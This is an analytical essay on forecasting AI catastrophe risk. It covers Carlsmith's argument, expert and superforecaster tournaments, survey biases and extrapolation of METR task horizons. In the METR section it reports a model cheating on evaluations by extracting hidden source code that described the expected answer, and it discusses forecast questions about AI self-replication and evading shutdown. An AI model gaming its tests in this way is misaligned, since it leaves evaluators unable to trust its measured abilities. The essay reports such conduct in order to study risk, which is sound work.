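Carlsmith had already warned of this bias in his report. In his replies to Soares, he argues that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, multiplying the probabilities is the right way to judge the prediction. Squeezing an argument into one or two steps can hide such requirements. He accepts that a common cause could link his premises, for example if civilization is generally incompetent or AI improves very suddenly. But he sees no obvious link between how hard AI is to make safe and how soon it arrives. He had also considered raising the probability of premise 5, because a world that has let AI do a trillion dollars of damage may already be close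 to losing control.

The number of steps explains only a small part of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. When Soares gave probabilities for all six premises, his total fell from 77% to 69%, which closed 8 points of the 72-point gap between them. Carlsmith's total was about 5% with either three or six premises, although he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of six when he wrote the three-premise version.

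Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct and the mistake lies in the numbers people put in, so Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that people give up the method entirely. A forecaster can guard against the mistake by picturing each later step in detail. For Carlsmith's fifth premise, this means imagining a world in which companies have released dangerous systems despite every incentive to be careful, the early warnings have failed and the damage has passed a trillion dollars. The forecaster can then reasonably ask whether the people who let all that happen would have a 60% chance of stopping it at that point.

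### When the model itself may be wrong

So far, the critics have changed the numbers in Carlsmith's argument but kept its structure, which may also be wrong. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a model includes the right steps and connects them correctly, not about the values of its inputs.

A chain with four links breaks if any link fails. Suppose an airplane with four engines crashes only if all four fail. If each link and each engine has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chain has a 34% chance of breaking and the airplane has a 0.01% chance of crashing. An engineer who mistook one structure for the other would be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000, even with perfect data on the parts.

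Carlsmith's model resembles the airplane, since everything has to go wrong before humanity loses power. Soares shows how to build one that resembles the chain. Suppose that to survive until 2070 humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research community that handles it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival is then 22.5%, and the chance of catastrophe 77.5%. Soares does not endorse these figures, but they are no more extreme than Carlsmith's, and they lead to the opposite conclusion. A forecaster choosing between the two models has to decide whether one success, such as a warning that people heed, would save humanity or whether several things must all go right.

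A model based on a list of known methods can also miss some routes to a catastrophe, and it can't include any that nobody has thought of. The Los Angeles Times describes a study in which Vermeer and his RAND colleagues examined three ways to cause extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They found that extinction could not be ruled out, but all three would require human action and anyone attempting them would face significant constraints. Carlsmith's fifth premise covers any method, including peaceful ones such as making money and gaining political influence, but this breadth makes its probability much harder to support with evidence.

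Even with the structure fixed, uncertain inputs can be summarized in more than one way. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but argues that "means are misleading" when the inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Bates prefers to report that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Suppose again that a catastrophe requires three steps, but that each step is independently equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance. In seven of the eight possible combinations, the risk of catastrophe is 8.1% or less, and in the eighth it is 73%. The average is 12.5%. The risk is probably below 10%, but someone who must act before finding out which combination is real should use the average, because it includes the one very dangerous case.

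The possibility that a model is wrong matters most when its output is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a model's estimate of the risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the real risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error. The same reasoning applies to Yampolskiy's 99.99%. If there is a 1% chance that the argument for it is mistaken and the risk is really 50%, the overall probability falls to 99.5%, and survival becomes about 50 times as likely.

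Bostrom has long argued that forecasters should allow for such errors. Narayanan and Kapoor, who quote him, reply that doing so guarantees a forecast will be a guess, because no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. They are right that the 1% in these examples must come from someone's judgment. But forecasters can at least publish the result of each model they took seriously and the weight they gave it. Someone who gave equal weight to Carlsmith's 5% and the survival model's 77.5% would get about 41%, and a critic could see that most of this figure depends on how far to trust the second model.

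## Basis in collected judgement: surveys, panels and tournaments

Someone who cannot decide how far to trust a model can ask many informed people for their own probabilities and take the median, the middle answer when they are ranked from lowest to highest. This often works better than asking one person, because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. It works less well when people share an error, perhaps from reading the same essays, because the median then has the same error.

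"The median expert says 5%" is a statement about a group's opinions. How informative it is about the risk depends on whom the researchers asked, how they asked for the number, who answered, and whether respondents gained anything by being accurate.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on ordinary surveys by paying people to be accurate and to persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists, including AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk. Over four stages they made individual forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both in teams. The tournament ran from June to 31 October, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

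Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

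The expert figures come from about 30 people, so recruiting a few different people could have changed them. The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030 and eight times for extinction by 2100.

Teams that gave low numbers argued that killing nearly everyone would be very hard even for a hostile AI, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. They also pointed out that earlier forecasts of advanced AI had failed.

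Doubt that AGI would arrive explains part of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts, but most of their disagreement would have remained even if they had agreed that AGI was coming. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the institute asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 if AGI exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the condition and six times with it.

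The superforecasters still prioritized AI despite the low probabilities they gave. When the institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, each gave AI the largest share.

It is difficult to pay participants for accuracy when the answer will not be known until 2100, so for dates after 2030 the institute rewarded them for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The best predictors gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth, the median for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the second figure comes from just five people. The best predictors may not be the best judges of the risk, because the superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing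 forecasts together.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either group's views. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. The people most worried about AI fit this account in one respect, since their long-range forecasts were particularly extreme but their short-range ones were not.

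Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one wrote that comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complex subjects and that they had wanted to set up calls. Another felt no connection to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. The institute's next study would test whether better conversations made a difference.

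### Three years of results

Accuracy on short-range questions might show whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

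The median forecast was more accurate than the individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one better than five-sixths of the field. But it was no more accurate than the formula that extended the trend.

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with the probabilities of catastrophe they gave. The correlations were all close to zero, so a reader who trusted only the most accurate quarter of participants would have no particular reason to worry more or less than one who trusted the least accurate quarter.

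On AI questions alone, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, although both groups underestimated progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had put the probability of this happening by then at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Across the olympiad and three tests of language models, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

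If someone had trusted both groups equally about the speed of AI progress, then by Bayes' theorem the olympiad result alone should shift their odds to 8.6 to 2.3 in favor of the experts, a probability of 79%. The other three results add less than they seem to, because all four measure the same few years of surprisingly fast progress.

But this is evidence about how fast AI improves, and someone who predicts that correctly can still be wrong about whether AI will kill anyone. The superforecasters' answers to the conditional question suggest that if they became certain AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 would rise to about 1%. That is still well below the experts' 3%, which had no such condition.

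### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

The institute's 2023 study of skeptics and worried people gave the two sides a better chance to argue the question than the tournament had. In the tournament, all 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1%. The institute expected the 11 worried participants to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Most discussion still took place in writing, but every two weeks each participant also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. Participants had to summarize each other's views and look for questions that might resolve their disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

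Discussion between the two groups made very little difference to their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them did so because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected after GPT-4 came out, rather than because of the skeptics' arguments.

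Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining disagreement. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

The worried group and the skeptics disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

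Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics. The skeptics spread this risk over the whole period, whereas the worried group placed most of it before 2100. The 20% and 0.12% figures alone do not show how close the groups were about the longer run.

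In making their forecasts, the skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics distrusted as a way to forecast. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that this difference might come from the positions themselves rather than from taste, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the historical record. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with a good forecasting record is a strong sign that this one is too.

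### What would have changed their minds

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 ideas for questions, most with an answer due by 2030, that might change people's minds about the risk up to 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates of the risk from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

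This sounds like stubbornness, but such small movements are almost inevitable, because a consistent person's overall probability is the weighted average of their conditional ones. Take a skeptic who gives a catastrophe a 0.12% chance and thinks there is a 20% chance that METR will make this discovery. Even if this skeptic believed that there was no risk at all without the discovery, the most they could believe after it is

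0.12% ÷ 20% = 0.6%

The discovery could move them to 20% only if they gave it at most a 0.6% chance of happening. A skeptic who says certain evidence would make them very worried, and who thinks that evidence is quite likely to appear, should already be somewhat worried.

The two groups would often be persuaded by different evidence. The worried participants cared most about whether alignment research succeeded. The skeptics would respond to new lethal technologies and to real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Short-term economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI ability would not have changed either group's views much. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks much more like the evidence the skeptics asked for than anything they had seen in 2023, so it would be well worth asking the same 22 people again.

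Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have noticed something new, but it makes a survey of a close community less informative than its size suggests, because 50 people who follow one another's opinions do not supply 50 independent judgments.

### Percentages and long odds

The format of a probability question can affect the answers more than the choice of respondents does. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, first asking for percentages. In a follow-up, it showed the same group ten example probabilities, several of them tiny, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. It then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X".

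| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The second AI figure is 600,000 times smaller than the first. No discovery about AI between the two surveys could justify such a change. The graduates probably had no definite probability in mind and chose a number that looked small on the scale in front of them. People who want to say "possible but very unlikely" might write 1% or 2% on a scale from 0% to 100%, but one in many millions when they see the odds of death by lightning for comparison.

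It would be a mistake to treat the smaller number as the true one, because it makes extinction by AI this century a third as likely as a particular newborn baby becoming president. Few people who thought about that comparison would stand by it. The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which caused the difference. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed separating the two effects by giving some people the very unlikely examples as percentages and others everyday examples as odds.

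How far this applies to experts is unknown. An employee of the institute, in the same discussion, expected the effect to be smaller for experts, because most had considered the subject before, and for superforecasters, because they are used to thinking in probabilities. Even a much weaker effect would matter. If a different form of the question lowered the experts' 3% for extinction by a factor of 100, it would become 0.03%, less than a tenth of the superforecasters' figure.

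The tournament's background material also gave experts reference points. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5% according to one reader. Some participants may have adjusted from that number without noticing, while others gave answers far from it. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that seven people, six of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero for extinction by AI. Among the answers above zero, the lowest twentieth were below about one in a million and the highest twentieth were above 37%.

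Researchers can guard against the problem by asking for the same probability both as a percentage and as "1 in X", then showing people their two answers side by side. Someone who answered 2% and "1 in 30 million" would then have to decide which they meant.

### Who answers

A survey's median can misrepresent a field if people who are more worried about the risk are more likely to respond. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 put the risk at 25% and 800 put it at 1%. Half of the first group answer the survey, but only a tenth of the second group do. The survey then has 100 answers of 25% and 80 answers of 1%, so its median is 25%, although four-fifths of the field would say 1%. The response rate in this example is 18%, about the same as the 17% for the 2022 AI Impacts survey.

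The tournament also had a selection problem. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the institute's announcement suspected that specialists who give up months of their spare time to debate the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that the world could end.

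In the follow-up study, the institute deliberately chose people for their opinions, so the 20% and the 0.12% reflect what each camp thinks but not how many people belong to it. Combining the two camps' forecasts would not help. By the end of the study, the highest skeptic was at 2% and the lowest worried participant at 2.4%, so the median of all 22 would be 2.2%, which depends entirely on the least typical member of each camp. It would have been higher with two more worried participants and no more skeptics.

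A survey from February 2026 is an extreme case of a selected sample. Its 59 respondents attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, and agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organizers acknowledge that people who work on a danger have usually already decided that it is serious. A commenter added that many of the guests shared a particular set of views and had received memos from prominent members of the same circle, though the organizers doubted that the memos had much influence.

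The safety leaders' 25% and the tournament experts' 3% are both for 2100, but they aren't comparable because they cover different events. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, whereas the summit question included disempowerment and did not limit the cause to AI. One summit guest put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The closest match to the summit question is the AI Impacts question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years, for which researchers' median answer in 2023 was 5%. The safety leaders' figure is five times the wider field's. Selection probably explains much of this difference, but the leaders also answered more than two years later and could include causes other than AI, which may explain some of it.

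The tournament's question about the deaths of more than 10% of humanity has an even closer match. In 2026, the institute's newer panel of experts forecast the same event by the same date. Its median was 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, while the tournament's AI experts had given 12% without assuming either. So a broader group, which includes economists and policy researchers, was less worried after four years of fast progress than about 30 AI experts had been before ChatGPT. The choice of experts seems to have affected the forecasts more than events between them did.

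Choosing people from a balance of professions may do little to balance opinions about AI. In the panel's first three surveys, which were mostly about AI progress and its effects, economists, computer scientists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists gave similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

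### A vote share reported as a probability

A report on even a well-chosen panel can mislead readers if it misdescribes what the members forecast. In November 2025, the institute published the panel's first results, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and with them reported a 23% chance of rapid progress. The panelists had forecast only how the panel would vote in 2030, and the institute later corrected the error.

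On 14 November, Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticized how the question presented its scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. Because the panel must choose the best match, "rapid" would also cover progress that fell somewhat short of the description or went far beyond it. The report had left out this qualification, and the institute agreed to add it. In an edit on 20 November, Bouchard raised the more serious problem that the question did not ask for a probability.

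Two panelists can both write 23% as the expected vote for "rapid" and still disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose the first thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that everyone on the panel will vote "rapid" if it happens and nobody will if it doesn't, and so expects an average vote of 23%. The second is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to exaggerate it and vote "rapid".

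Titotal found that a footnote in the report had also misdescribed the question, and raised this with the institute before it corrected the wording. The question was one of 18 in the report, and the other forecasts did not depend on it. But the correction could only change the description, because the panelists never gave their own probabilities of rapid progress and nobody can work them out from the votes they predicted.

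## Basis in measured trends: extrapolating AI capability

The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists had to judge how fast AI would progress up to 2030. A forecaster can also extrapolate, by measuring how fast AI has improved so far and assuming it continues at the same rate. People who forecast AI most often extrapolate METR's task horizon. This can help to show when AI will be able to do something dangerous, which is one step in an argument like Carlsmith's, but it doesn't show whether AI would then do it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover.

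### How METR measures a task horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it hires to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for most of 2026, has 228 self-contained tasks whose results a computer can check. The shortest take a person a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours.

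An AI model then attempts every task several times. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, and METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ H)^β)

L is the length of the task. H and β are the values that best fit the curve to a particular model. H is the model's 50% task horizon, because the probability of success is 1/2 when L = H. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for L gives the 80% task horizon, H × (1/4)^(1/β).

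For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR put H at about 12 hours. If β is 0.6, the model has a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, 80% for a task of 1.2 hours, 50% for 12 hours and 33% for a working week of 40 hours. Someone who needs it to succeed four times out of five can therefore use it for tasks of up to about an hour.

A 12-hour task horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours. It is commonly misread as the time a model can work alone (METR 2026), but models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model with a 50% horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time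 at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone who works on the same code every day might need far less time.

### From a straight line to a date

METR plots each model's task horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so the distance from one hour to two is the same as from 100 hours to 200. If the models lie on a straight line, the task horizon always takes the same time to double, which is exponential growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

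If growth continues at that steady rate, the task horizon at time t is

H(t) = H0 × 2^((t − t0)/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the starting date t0 and d is the doubling time. The time needed to reach a longer horizon H is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

t − t0 = d × log2(H ÷ H0)

Twelve hours must double 3.8 times to reach a working month of 167 hours, and 7.4 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) published three doubling times, which differ in how far back their data go. The table applies each one from February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out.

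| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 11 months (January 2027) | 1.8 years (late 2027) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 16 months (mid-2027) | 2.6 years (autumn 2028) |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 24 months (early 2028) | 4.0 years (early 2030) |

The choice of starting year changes the answer more than the statistical uncertainty in a single fit does. METR's error range for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, which puts the working year between 2.2 and 3.3 years away. Changing the starting year gives estimates from 1.8 to 4.0 years. Recent models better reflect current methods, but there are few of them, and METR gives no error range for the 89-day figure. A longer period includes more models and reduces the risk of mistaking a brief burst for a lasting trend, but some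 of those models predate ChatGPT.

An error in the starting value matters less. If Opus 4.6's true task horizon was 6 hours instead of 12, every projected date is later by one doubling time, which is about four months if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

The three doubling times also predate March 2026, when METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes it. A 20% reduction removes about a third of a doubling, so over two years of growth it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to roughly 93 days.

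Replacing part of the task suite had a larger effect. In January METR had expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. With the new tasks, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper although the models had not changed.

METR published newer results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length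 is doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is twice what the 2019–2025 trend implied for the end of 2026, which a METR employee put at somewhat less than 20 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

If we again start from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a working month in April 2027 and a working year in May 2028. Both dates fall between those in the first two rows of the table.

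### Where the measurements run out

Extrapolating the trend to 2,000 hours goes far beyond anything METR has tested. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of those. For the other 26 it relies on estimates, which are often wrong by a factor of two or three. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, so its time horizons for the best models are probably too high. Its rough correction lowers them by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

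The suite has so few long tasks that a handful can decide the result. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out the public tasks reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did so well on a few tasks about optimizing AI software. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Earlier measurements also depended on a small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks.

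A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The better results on short tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Cheating was an even bigger problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's task horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Going from 11 hours to 270 takes 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Changing the starting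 year in the table shifts the date when the task horizon reaches a working month by less than that.

Doublings also may not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that, for AI, 30-minute tasks are barely harder than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, so the trend since 2023 includes this easier stretch and may overstate the pace of progress. But growth did not slow afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours a year later, a doubling about every 100 days.

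### Tasks with no answer key

Most of METR's tasks had results that a computer can check, and AI is especially good at such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, explains that developers have improved AI's coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. This method is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. In its November update, METR included some work of this kind by asking models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

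Transformer's *Against the METR graph* had raised the problem earlier. It points out that none of the models in METR's original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the "messier" half of the tasks, those most like real work, though those models are now old. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tried to estimate task horizons for other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer, from less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed widely between kinds of task.

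Records of AI's real work are a better check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed research tasks at the company on their own. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work is therefore a few hours, far shorter than the working week METR reports.

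Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that progress on real work is also much slower than the charts suggest. By his calculation, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Whether progress is slow depends on the success rate, as fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four figures shows. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks gives:

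| Task horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly more slowly than METR's. At the pace in the second row, the 80% horizon would take more than a year and a half to double. Both rows are rough, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October. The second row is especially rough because it assumes that the curve holds for tasks much shorter than any in the data. Still, the rows suggest that AI's ability to do long tasks improved faster than its reliability on short ones.

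The relevant row depends on the danger. An AI that must act for months without a serious mistake needs high reliability, but one that can try to break into a thousand computers needs only one success. Repeated attempts help less when failures are on tasks the model can never do, as a third of GPT-5's were.

### The Epoch index and tests with a ceiling

Because a single suite of tasks soon becomes too easy, some forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead. The research organization Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The index can keep rising as harder tests replace easier ones. But if one model scores ten points more than another, readers can't tell from the index alone what the better one can do.

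People interpret ECI points by converting them into task horizons. Naam reports a rule of thumb, based on the models METR has tested, that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Small errors in this rule become large over a long extrapolation. A 35-point rise multiplies the horizon by 128 at five points per doubling, but by only 57 at six. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models can do tasks of 30–40 hours. This is close to the working week estimated from METR's new tasks, so the conversion is not yet far off.

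The trend in the index also depends on which models people include. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the pace has stayed the same apart from one jump at Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes progress since October 2025 about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR's staff had access to the company's internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

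Benchmarks scored as a percentage have a ceiling of 100%, so a flat line near the top is no evidence that AI has stopped improving. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests how efficiently an AI learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with special software from OpenAI to manage its work, and 62.7% with the neutral software that ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, uses for all models. Even a model ten times as capable could gain only 0.1 points with OpenAI's software, so a chart of those scores would level off, while scores with the neutral software could still rise by 37.3 points.

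A nearly perfect score also does not show that AI has mastered everything the test's name suggests. ARC Prize says its puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules and do not capture the complexity of real life. To extend the trend, a forecaster has to switch to a harder test, which may not measure the same ability.

### What has to stay the same

Every extrapolation is a forecast with three conditions: whatever caused the past growth continues, the measure still means the same thing at much higher levels, and no limit is close. There is reason to doubt the second condition, because some tests have too few long tasks and benchmarks differ from real work. Whether the other two hold depends on why AI has been improving.

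The case for trusting long trends is that they often outlast their individual causes. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for roughly half a century, although people repeatedly predicted it would stop. Whenever one technique reached its limit, engineers found another. METR's trend has likewise continued through several changes in how companies train AI. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth or growth that becomes infinite at a certain date.

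The same industry also shows that a measured trend can stop. Chip makers rapidly raised the clock speed of processors, the number of steps they take per second, until the early 2000s, when the chips became too hot. If clock speed had doubled every two years from 3 gigahertz in 2003, a processor in 2023 would have run at about 3,000 gigahertz, but the fastest ones sold that year reached about 6 gigahertz.

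METR has seen no sign that growth in the task horizon is slowing, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the trend will continue. Suppose that the horizon follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve with a limit of 400 hours, so that AI never reaches a horizon of one working year. At 40 hours, the growth rate would have fallen by only 10%. The doubling time would have lengthened from 3.6 months to four, a change too small to notice in such noisy data.

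Rising costs could impose such a limit. If each doubling of the task horizon made a new model 50% more expensive, the 5.6 doublings from a working week to a working year would raise the cost of a model from, say, $10 billion to nearly $100 billion. Companies might manage one such increase, but they could not repeat it every 20 months for long. Some of the recent speed may also be a one-time gain. Developers were able to increase their spending on reinforcement learning quickly because it started as a small part of their budgets. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do.

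Computing power can run short even when there is money, because factories for advanced chips, power stations and the power lines to data centers all take years to build. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that the recent doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold AI back, but doesn't rule out a shortage later. The cause of the faster pace also matters. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with AI research. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs can explain much of it, which would make the faster pace more vulnerable to a shortage of money.

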